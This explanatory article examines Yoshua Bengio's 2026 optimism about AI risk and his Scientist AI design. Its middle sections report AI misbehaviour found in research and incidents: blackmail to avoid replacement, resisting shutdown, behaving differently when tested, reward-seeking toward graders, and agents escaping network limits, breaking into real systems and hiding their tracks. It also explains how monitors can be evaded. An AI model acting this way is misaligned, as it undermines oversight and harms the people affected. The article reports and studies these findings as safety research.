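# Yoshua Bengio's January 2026 optimism about AI risk and the technical fix behind it

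## What did Bengio tell Fortune in January 2026?

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the pioneers of deep learning. Nearly all of today's AI systems use this technique, which trains large neural networks on examples. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Around 2000, he worked out a way for a network to represent the meaning of words as numbers. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, Pomeroy and Whiting credit this work with transforming how machines translate and understand language. According to his website, Bengio is the most-cited living scientist in any field.

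He is also one of the best-known people to warn that AI could end in catastrophe. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio played with it for a few months, at first with excitement. Then he began to think about how hard it is to be sure that a neural network will behave well. He had read the arguments before, but he told the World Economic Forum podcast Radio Davos that he was moved by thinking about his grandchild, then one year old, and whether the child would have a life, or live in a democracy, in twenty years.

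On 15 January 2026, the business magazine Fortune published an interview with Bengio, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), which reported that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He attributed this to his research on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions about the world and have no goals of its own.

He does this research at LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that he launched in June 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. Its researchers aim to build non-agentic AI for scientific discovery and for overseeing AI agents.

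### The problem he thinks he can solve

Bengio's claim makes sense only in light of how companies build AI now. A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. The first and most expensive stage of training is pretraining. The network receives billions or trillions of examples, most of them written by people, and the training procedure adjusts its internal connections until it predicts the next word well (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word).

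After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some outputs and penalises it for others. The rewards may come from people's ratings of its answers or from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems and coding. Bengio distrusts both stages because he thinks pretraining on human text copies human drives along with human knowledge, and reinforcement learning teaches a system to pursue results in ways nobody chose.

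This training increasingly produces agents, which are AI systems that choose actions to bring about an outcome. A user sets a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans the steps, uses tools such as a web browser, and works with little supervision.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues outcomes that its developers and users did not intend. A present-day example is a chatbot that flatters a vulnerable user and endorses a dangerous plan. The possible result of misalignment that frightens Bengio most is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

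Specialists disagree widely about how likely that is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, chaired by Bengio. Some consider such scenarios implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch the problem in time. Others take even human extinction seriously. So Bengio's alarm was not a consensus view even before he said it had lessened.

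### What he said

Bengio told Goldman that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" about where AI was heading and "had no notion of how we could fix the problem." Because of his work at LawZero, he was now "very confident" that it is possible to build AI systems without "hidden goals, hidden agendas".

Bengio wants to begin with a system that tries to understand the world without acting in it, while most AI companies are racing to build agents that book flights, write code or replace workers. A Scientist AI, as Goldman outlines it, would give truthful answers based on transparent, probabilistic reasoning. It would not be trained to satisfy users or achieve any other outcome, so it would not try to persuade, flatter or please anyone. Bengio argues that, without goals, it would have far less reason to manipulate people or deceive them strategically. He contrasted it with current models,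 some of which have misled or threatened people in laboratory tests, as when Anthropic's Claude attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

He wants it to speed up scientific discovery and to serve as an independent check on the agents that companies are building anyway. In the longer run, he imagines developers building more capable systems on top of the honest core, which they could audit and constrain. This longer-term plan is easy to miss in the article, but it makes his proposal much more ambitious than one for an AI that only answers questions.

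Bengio said he was increasingly sure that researchers could build such a system within "a reasonable number of years". Doing it in that time, he said, means "we might be able to actually have an impact" before AI agents become so powerful that their misalignment "causes terrible problems". He gave no date for either the fix or such agents. Speaking at Davos within days of the article, he called himself agnostic on whether really dangerous capabilities were years away, or a decade or two. He was sure there was a solution, but said whether there would be time to engineer and deploy it was "another question".

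### The headline and the article

Fortune's headline was that Bengio "says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks", but none of his quoted remarks goes that far. He uses the word "fix" once in the article, when he says he had no notion of one before. Goldman writes that what changed was "not a single breakthrough, but a line of thinking" that persuaded Bengio there was a path forward. The article describes Scientist AI almost entirely in terms of what it would and would not do. Bengio claimed that people can build such a system, but he did not say that LawZero had built one.

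The occasion for the interview was an announcement rather than a new result. LawZero (2026) named the first members of its board and of an advisory council the same day. The announcement contains biographies, fundraising plans and a mission statement, but no technical findings.

The "big margin" is also ambiguous. According to the headline, Bengio has become more optimistic about "humanity's future", but according to the caption to his photograph, the research has shifted his outlook on "AI safety". Bengio himself distinguishes the two. He told Goldman that a technical solution would not be sufficient, because even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". He seems to have been far more hopeful than before about the engineering but still quite gloomy about the politics.

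Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen by a big margin, but it rose from despair, so the interview doesn't establish how likely he now thinks a catastrophe is. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and produces a podcast, recalled that Bengio had put the probability of catastrophe at 20% in 2023 and asked whether it had since gone up or down. Bengio declined to say. He said that there are no scientific data from which to calculate such a figure, and that it "could be small, it could be large". He added that he is an optimist by nature, but that it does not matter much whether he is one.

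Other outlets then reported a stronger claim. Gairola (2026) rewrote the Fortune story as *Yoshua Bengio Declares 'I'm Now Very Confident'*, published the same morning, and described Bengio as confident that humanity can create "Honest, Transparent Superintelligent AI", where superintelligent means far more capable than people. The remark Gairola relied on was about "AI systems" without hidden goals and included none of those three adjectives. In May, 80,000 Hours wrote in the blurb for *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that Bengio believed he had worked out how to make AI "incapable of deception", but in the episode he says several times that the research is not guaranteed to succeed.

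Goldman includes one caveat about the technical claim, writing that Bengio admits his view is not common among the researchers and organisations that work on catastrophic risks from AI. These are the people most likely to share his fears, so he cannot attribute their doubts to complacency. Wiblin, introducing the 80,000 Hours interview, summarised the critics' case that the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter.

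Bengio also told Goldman why he thinks clever people at AI companies believe their work is good for the world. "Psychologists call it motivated cognition," he said, explaining that people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image. He said he had done the same earlier in his career, until he thought about his children. The explanation applies just as well to Bengio now, since he has staked the rest of his career on one research programme and has grown more confident in it. He seems to recognise this. In the later interview he said that everyone wants to feel good about their work, "including me, so that will induce a bias".

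### What had changed his mind

Bengio had already proposed Scientist AI in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025). He described an AI that is not an agent and suggested using it to monitor AIs that are. The idea alone therefore does not explain his optimism in January 2026.

Bengio gave his fullest explanation of the change in his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, recorded on 16 April 2026. Wiblin said that Bengio had been keen on the approach a year earlier but had become much more optimistic in the last six months. Bengio said the reason was "mostly the mathematical work" of the previous eight months or so. He said he had held the high-level intuitions for almost two years and had spent those eight months turning them into something "much more formal and much more precise": a set of training conditions under which the probability of the AI doing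 something bad of its own accord is vanishingly small.

Counting back eight months gives about August 2025, so the Fortune interview came a little past the middle of this work. Nobody outside could check it. Even in April, when Wiblin asked why the companies were not investing in the idea, Bengio said that they did not really understand what he was doing and that, "to their credit, I haven't put out the math yet". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) first appeared in June, five months after the article. In January, Fortune's readers therefore had only a very distinguished scientist's testimony about his own unpublished results. That testimony deserves some weight, particularly because three years earlier he had no idea how to fix the problem, but it is evidence about his state of mind more than about AI.

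The mathematics uses two terms from Bayesian statistics. A prior is the probability someone assigns to a statement before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the updated probability after seeing it.

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 20% chance that the bridge ahead is closed. A passer-by says that it is. Passers-by, let us suppose, say this 90% of the time when the bridge really is closed, and 10% of the time when it is open, because they are muddled or out of date. In 100 such trips the bridge is closed on 20, and the driver hears a correct warning on 18 of them. It is open on the other 80, and he hears a false warning on 8. Of 26 warnings, 18 are true. In symbols:

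P(closed | warning) = P(warning | closed) × P(closed) / P(warning) = 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The vertical bar means "given". The prior was 20% and the posterior is about 69%. The driver is certain that the man said the bridge was closed, but much less certain that it is closed. Much of Bengio's proposal depends on distinguishing between what someone said and whether it is true.

The core of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a trained network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its target, in the notation of Bengio and colleagues, is

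P<sub>n</sub>(·) = P<sub>0</sub>(· | D<sub>n</sub>)

where P<sub>0</sub> is the prior, D<sub>n</sub> is a dataset of n examples, and P<sub>n</sub> is the posterior that results. The driver's sum involves one statement and one piece of evidence. The Predictor has to approximate the same operation for any statement that a person could put into words, in the light of everything in its training data, and no computer could do that exactly.

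Bengio and colleagues use "honest" more narrowly than Fortune does, to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic. Calibrated means that about 70% of the statements to which the Predictor gives a 70% chance should turn out to be true. Non-strategic means that the answer depends on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on the answer's possible effects. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because it may have too little data, a poor prior or too little computing power to come close to the posterior. So when Goldman writes of a system that gives "truthful answers", the underlying claim is that the system would have no reason to slant its answers, which doesn't guarantee that they would be right.

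In April, Bengio acknowledged that the guarantee has limits. It covers harm an AI does because of goals nobody intended it to have, but not harm people do with the system. He described the conditions as sufficient for safety but perhaps not necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be safe, but the mathematics can't be used to establish whether it is. He agreed with Wiblin that the first versions would be scrappy and said "probably the math doesn't apply" to them, though he thought they would probably be fine. He said the full recipe was "not something that's going to take a decade" because it reuses most of the tools companies already have and mainly changes what the network is trained to do and the form of the data it receives.

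## Why does Bengio expect today's training methods to produce hidden goals?

When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he wrote that AI models were showing deception, cheating, lying, hacking and self-preservation (Fortune, 2025). AI companies do not set out to build models that flatter people or resist being switched off. Bengio attributes such behaviour to implicit agency, which he and his colleagues define as goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify and may not be able to detect from what the system says. The goals behind it are the "hidden goals" he talked about in January.

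Bengio hypothesizes in his September 2026 essay, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that hidden goals come from both stages of training, the imitation of human text and the rewards that follow. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means that it behaves as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded, much as a plant seeks sunlight. His argument does not require the system to have experiences.

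### Copying people

People usually write for a purpose, such as selling a car, winning an argument or keeping a job. A network that learns to predict their words also learns how people pursue their goals. Bengio argues that the text reflects these goals, and that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are pervasive themes in it.

A model can predict what people with those goals would do without having the goals itself, just as a novelist can write a convincing poisoner without wanting to poison anyone. But the prediction can do harm if a company lets the model act on it. For example, a network might predict that a cornered executive would now send a threatening email. If the company has connected the network to an email account, the network could send that threat to a real person. For this part of the problem, Bengio proposes contextualization, which rewrites the training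 data so that the network treats people's words as evidence about those people.

### Rewarding results

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for reaching correct answers after writing a private "chain of thought", and for completing tasks with software tools. In alignment training, they reward behaviour that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts the raters would approve of.

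Human approval is an imprecise training target because raters can only score what they see and believe. A flattering falsehood may therefore score better than an unwelcome truth. Bengio thinks this explains sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. Most people who use chatbots have come across it, so this part of his diagnosis doesn't depend on lab experiments.

Adding safety rules to the rewards may not help. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a completed mission is worth 10 points. An agent that keeps the rules completes it half the time, and one that breaks them completes it nine times in ten. The monitor catches one violation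 in ten and deducts 20 points. The expected scores are:

keeping the rules: 0.5 × 10 = 5

breaking the rules: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

Training will then favour breaking the rules. If the monitor caught a quarter of violations, breaking the rules would be worth only 4 points, and training would favour following them. But an agent could also restore its score by getting better at evading the monitor, so Baum argues that more training can make such a system less safe. Baum also doubts that alignment training is enough, because an agent that can tell it from ordinary work may learn to respect the rules only during that training.

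This is an argument about incentives, and whether it holds depends on how strong those incentives are. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) agree in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. But they find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance when an audit will come. Bengio would rather remove the incentive. His requirement of consequence-invariance forbids any training that favours the Predictor for the effects of its answers.

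### Why an agent might resist being switched off

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to cut its electricity bill over the coming year. If someone switches the agent off in March, it can't cut the bill in April. An agent that can work this out has a reason to stay on, even if it has no fear of death. The same would be true if the company had asked it to raise the bill. Researchers call staying on an instrumental goal, because it is useful for reaching other goals. Bengio's examples of such goals are staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it.

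Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has long rejected this line of thought. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave animals their survival instinct and that intelligence alone would not give one to a machine. In an online debate that year, LeCun added that a robot sent to fetch coffee has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that its designers can build safeguards into its objective.

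The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). An agent may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want, which would count in favour of shutting down when asked. He therefore argues that although self-preservation helps with one goal, it may not help with all of the agent's goals taken together. The argument that an agent would resist shutdown needs still stronger assumptions if the agent's actions are leading to a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would wreck many of its other goals too.

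These are good replies to the claim that every intelligent machine must want to survive, but Bengio makes a narrower claim about systems that companies train on human writing and then reward for results. Although evolution did not shape language models, they copy the writing of people it did shape. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether this produces a survival drive in practice.

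### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic published the best-known experiment in 2025. Its researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. Each model could read every email and send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and that the company would replace the model that same day. The researchers closed off the honest alternatives by implying in the emails that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind about the replacement and that his superiors were out of reach.

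In some runs, the researchers gave the model a goal, usually to serve American interests, that clashed with the company's new direction. In others, they gave it no goal and told it that its replacement would have the same priorities. In a second scenario, the model faced no threat of replacement but could leak defence blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal. The table shows the share of 100 runs in which each of several models took the harmful action.

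| Model | Blackmail, with a clashing goal and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with the threat alone | Leaking secrets, with a clashing goal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% | 76% |

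When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflicting goal, none blackmailed anyone and only one leaked secrets, in 1 of 100 runs, so the models were responding to those pressures.

GPT-4.1 behaved as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. It usually used blackmail when it had a mission to protect and almost never when it had none. Claude Opus 4 fits the theory less well, because it blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs even when it had no assigned mission and its successor shared its priorities. That looks more like imitating a character who wants to live. Anthropic could not tell whether the cause was a desire for survival, poor reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up, and suspected a mixture.

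Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals, in opposing pairs, and it leaked secrets at least occasionally under all of them. But the rate ranged from 84% when the goal was to protect individual autonomy to 2% when it was to put ethical principles first. Thorstad's point about the content of goals seems very important here.

A year later, company researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered in *Teaching Claude Why* whether reward training had encouraged the blackmail, and concluded that it mostly had not. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that in an unfamiliar job with tools, the model fell back on pretraining and treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model misbehaved less after the researchers trained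 it on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, although none of the stories were written to address blackmail. The company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to preserve itself, in a post that appears in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

For Claude, then, the blackmail is evidence for imitation as a cause, but it is weaker evidence against reward than it first appears. Kutasov and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning made their models behave better, but they were rewarding harmlessness. Rewarding models for completing tasks could have a different effect.

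The scenario was also contrived. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced a choice between failure and harm, and that mentioning the affair right next to the shutdown may have prompted the models to use it. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in real use.

### Working past a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test, which Thorstad describes. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to get each new one. Partway through, they told each model that its next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

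Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown request, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2% once they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

These models had been told to finish the problems, and the shutdown would have stopped them. The result therefore fits either a habit of completing tasks, which reward training could well instil, or a confused attempt to obey two conflicting instructions. It fits a fear of death less well, because a team at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting when the team explained how to carry out the shutdown. They also stopped when the team told them the reason for it, that they would be wiped and then replaced by a more capable system, which should have made a model imitating a frightened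 character resist harder.

None of these experiments varied the training, so they can't establish that reward caused the behavior. Thorstad adds that the models were tested on a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and that the stubborn resistance came mostly from one of the thirteen models.

### Models that recognise a test

Experiments like these are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer ones did better than older ones from the same company. These scores measure how well models can recognize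 tests when asked, and models may not consider whether a situation is a test without being prompted.

Anthropic saw a hint of the effect on behaviour in its blackmail experiment. In 500 further runs, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. Anthropic says nobody can be sure that those statements reflect what drove the model's behaviour. If they do, the artificial set-up may have made the model look better than it is.

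The best evidence that reward produces this kind of calculation comes from OpenAI, whose researchers examined versions of o3 saved during training, before any safety training. During reinforcement learning on capabilities alone, the share of alignment test runs in which the model wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also wrote more about graders, monitors and hidden checks. This happened even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain it. But the model did not consistently misbehave more, and in one test its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

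Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, then tested whether such a model does what it believes the grader will reward. They made two copies of a saved version of o3 and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward one coding style, while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. A model whose only goal is to satisfy the user should use the user's preferred style in both cases. The copies often used the graders' preferred style instead. This tendency was stronger in versions saved later in reinforcement learning, while the influence of other authorities changed little. In two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty.

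That comes close to directly demonstrating Bengio's claim about reward, at least for one model, but the result may not hold generally. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, posted on 4 December 2026, vigji reported trying the same method on Olmo 3 without seeing the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Olmo also shows that a model's remarks about being tested can have several sources. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, gave successive versions of the model 444 harmful or adversarial requests. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of its chains of thought mentioned the possibility of a test. The rate jumped when the developers trained the model on sample answers, probably because another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, had written them, and 21% of those the researchers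 checked contained such remarks. A further stage of training on preferred answers cut the rate sharply, and reinforcement learning then raised it again by about half on average. Reward and imitation therefore both contributed, though the imitation was mostly of another AI model.

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that Claude Sonnet 4.5's test awareness seems to have come mainly from alignment training. Both this and the OpenAI result point to a cause after pretraining. The speaker also said that a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test.

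### The incidents of 2026

In his September essay, Bengio describes real-world incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, including cyberattacks.

In the most serious case, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got past their network restrictions in July and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gans and Holden recount that many of the agents already had the answers they needed. They kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, and they looked for ways to defeat that check. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found that some agents had developed ways to disguise the record of what they had done.

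In an earlier, milder incident in June, agents working on a web search task pooled their answers on an obscure German wiki, according to research summarised in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026).

Both cases look like results of reward-based training. The agents were trying to get a better result on their task, and neither account mentions an attempt to survive. This is stronger evidence than a scenario set in a fictional office, because the agents broke into real systems that nobody had set up to tempt them. But the agents at Hugging Face had been told to hack something, so it is less surprising that they hacked the wrong things than it would be for agents assigned to do accounting. Nobody compared these agents with ones trained in another way, so Bengio's explanation remains an inference from the pattern.

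These agents were working on tests and assigned tasks, so the incidents don't show how often ordinary users encounter this behaviour. OpenAI searched samples of its everyday traffic for reasoning about graders and monitoring. It confirmed cases in about 0.01% of recent conversations between its staff and Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

### Can developers train the goals out?

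The best argument developers have for keeping their present methods is that if bad characters in the training data cause bad behaviour, good characters might cure it. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations like the blackmail test, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave thoughtful ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%. They did as well with a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In another experiment, they used stories and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

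The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Claude's earlier score of 96% therefore doesn't describe current models.

A zero on one test can be misleading, however. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since published a follow-up describing new failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records and hid a code change. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. The July incident supports the part of Bengio's diagnosis about rewards, so progress on Claude's character answers his worry about imitation much better than his worry about reward.

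Other researchers doubt that imitation is a serious danger. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argued that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. They rebutted six arguments that it might, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking control and pursuing its own goals. Their case builds on an intuition that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had made precise in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The learner in that paper deliberately underestimates how likely the person it copies is to take each action, and uses the remaining probability to ask that person for help. It asks less often as it learns. Any disaster that would have been unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator.

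Cohen is also a co-author of the 2026 Scientist AI paper, which attributes implicit agency partly to imitation. The two positions are compatible, because an AI that copied people faithfully might lie to keep its job, as people do, without being able to threaten everyone. Bengio and colleagues worry about human-like drives combined with superhuman abilities, and companies use reinforcement learning to push models' abilities beyond what imitation alone would produce. If Cohen and Hutter are right, giving up that kind of training would remove most of the risk of extinction, and fixing the problems with imitation would matter mainly for getting honest answers.

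## How would a Scientist AI learn what is true rather than what people say?

An AI that imitated people perfectly would still be a poor guide to what is true, because people are often wrong and sometimes lie. Telling it to make only true statements would not solve the problem, because it would respond to that request as people do, and some people who promise the truth are lying or mistaken. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues made this point in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), the founding document of Scientist AI.

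### The first design and the second

In the 2025 system, a world model would generate theories about the causes behind the data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Each theory's weight would depend on how well it predicted the data and how short it was. Its prior probability would halve with every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory ten bits longer than its rival would start out about a thousand times less probable, and would have to assign the data about a thousand times more probability to get equal weight.

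The inference machine would then average the answers of all the theories by weight. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one implies that a new drug is poisonous and the other that it is safe. An ordinary network may settle on either one and answer with confidence. The average gives a 50% chance that the drug is poisonous, which is a much better answer for a doctor.

Bengio and his co-authors separated the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works often takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large neural network. The program AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games it generated from the rules. In the same way, the world model would generate practice questions for the inference machine, so accuracy would depend more on computing power than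 on the supply of data. The authors acknowledged that researchers had tried the proposed training methods only on small theories in narrow domains.

The 2025 paper already distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true", but mostly leaves the system to work out the difference. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues make the distinction a rule for every item of training data and require the network to estimate the truth of each claim it reads.

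They also divide the work differently. In 2025, both parts were supposed to handle uncertainty in the correct Bayesian way. Now a single network, the Predictor, assigns all the probabilities, and a second component, the Explainer, only suggests what to consider. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls these the estimator and the generator, and argues that only the estimator needs to be neutral. That seems like an improvement, since developers would have to make one component trustworthy instead of two.

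### Statements instead of words

The Predictor works with statements that are either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is one, even though nobody yet knows whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not, but adding context can turn them into statements such as "Yoshua said hello" and "Yoshua prefers red to other colours". Each statement becomes a variable that equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor's example answer for the Montreal statement is a probability of 0.05.

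Language models also compute probabilities, but of words. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" and "At sea level, the boiling point of water is 100°C" are alternative ways to continue a text, so a higher probability for one leaves less for the other. But both statements are true, so a system that estimates the probability that a statement is true should give each a value close to 1.

Working with statements also lets the system calculate how strong an argument is. If each of an argument's three steps has a probability of 0.9 given the steps before it, the probability that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The system couldn't calculate this from the probabilities of the words used to write the argument.

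Bengio and colleagues assume that a causal model underlies the statements. Such a model lists the direct causes of each variable and gives a rule, with some random noise, for how they determine its value. For example, it would list rain as a cause of wet pavement, but not the reverse. The prior assigns some probability to every causal model that can be written as a computer program, with more for shorter programs.

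### Sorting records from claims

Contextualization sorts the training data into two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, a program's output or a proven statement. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, with details of who said it, where and when. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the society did say this, whether or not the claim itself is correct.

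Fornasiere and colleagues observe that even when a statement is false, it is true that a particular source made it at a particular time. For example, Ptolemy was wrong that the Sun goes round the Earth, but he did write it. Contextualization therefore lets developers train on nearly all the text they use now without endorsing its claims. LawZero says the Predictor would treat instructions the same way, taking "ignore all previous instructions" as evidence that someone wrote those words rather than as a command to obey.

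Labelling too much as fact is dangerous, while labelling too little does limited harm because a claim from a reliable source can still be strong evidence. Bayes' rule gives an observed fact a probability of 1, which later evidence cannot lower. For example, it is safer to record "the thermometer read 21°C" as a fact than "the temperature was 21°C". If the thermometer was broken, the second statement would force the system to interpret all other evidence as if the temperature had been 21°C.

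Where LawZero would draw the line between factual statements and communication acts is not entirely clear. Its examples of factual statements include "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer", which scientists inferred from many studies and did not measure directly. But the 2026 paper treats scientific theories that people have communicated as communication acts, so that the Predictor does not have to treat the current consensus as true. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but not how to do it. They expect some labelling errors, and suggest data checks and extra caution where safety is at stake.

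### A target that nobody can compute

The Predictor's target is the posterior P<sub>n</sub>, given all these records. Bengio and colleagues write Q for the Predictor and require a training score J such that

J(P<sub>n</sub>) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q that differs from P<sub>n</sub>

The Predictor is trained to minimize the score. Answers skewed toward pleasing users or agreeing with the majority would differ from the posterior and so raise the score.

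But developers cannot mark the Predictor's answers against a posterior that no computer can calculate exactly. What they can do is check whether the answers fit together. For any claim and any report of it, the rules of probability require that

P(claim) × P(report | claim) = P(report) × P(claim | report)

If a network's four numbers don't satisfy this equation, at least one of them must be wrong, and training can reduce the mismatch without anyone knowing the right answer. Bengio and colleagues describe their training as removing inconsistencies, though they don't specify a formula for J. Consistency isn't enough, because false beliefs can also be consistent with each other, so the training also needs the prior and the fixed records.

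### Five websites and a trial

Suppose a website says that a herbal tea lowers blood pressure. Contextualization records that the site made this claim. The system treats the claim itself as a latent variable, a statement whose truth it did not observe and has to infer.

When the Predictor explains a record of the form "A said X", Bengio and colleagues require the possible explanations to include "X is true". There may be others, such as that A sells tea. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this rule forces the network to assign a probability to X, but not to accept X as true.

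Now for some invented numbers. Before reading the site, the Predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.10. Sites like this one would make the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Then

P(tea works | site says so) = 0.8 × 0.10 / (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

Odds make the calculation easier when there are several sites. The claim starts at 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Five reports multiply them by about 135, which gives 15 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Independence is a strong condition, because it means that for someone who already knew whether the tea worked, one site's claim would not help predict another's.

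If four of the sites just copied the fifth, they would have repeated its claim whether or not the tea worked, so their reports add no evidence and the probability stays at 0.23.

Then researchers run a trial and measure no fall in blood pressure, a result 20 times more likely if the tea is useless than if it works. The measurement goes into the data as a fact, but the conclusion that the tea is useless does not, because the trial might have missed a real effect by chance. With five independent sites, the odds that the tea works fall from 15 to 1 to about 0.75 to 1.

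| Evidence | Probability that the tea works | Share of sources saying that it works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | – |
| One site | 0.23 | 100% |
| Five independent sites | 0.94 | 100% |
| Five copies of one site | 0.23 | 100% |
| Five independent sites and the trial | 0.43 | 83% |
| Five copies of one site and the trial | 0.01 | 83% |

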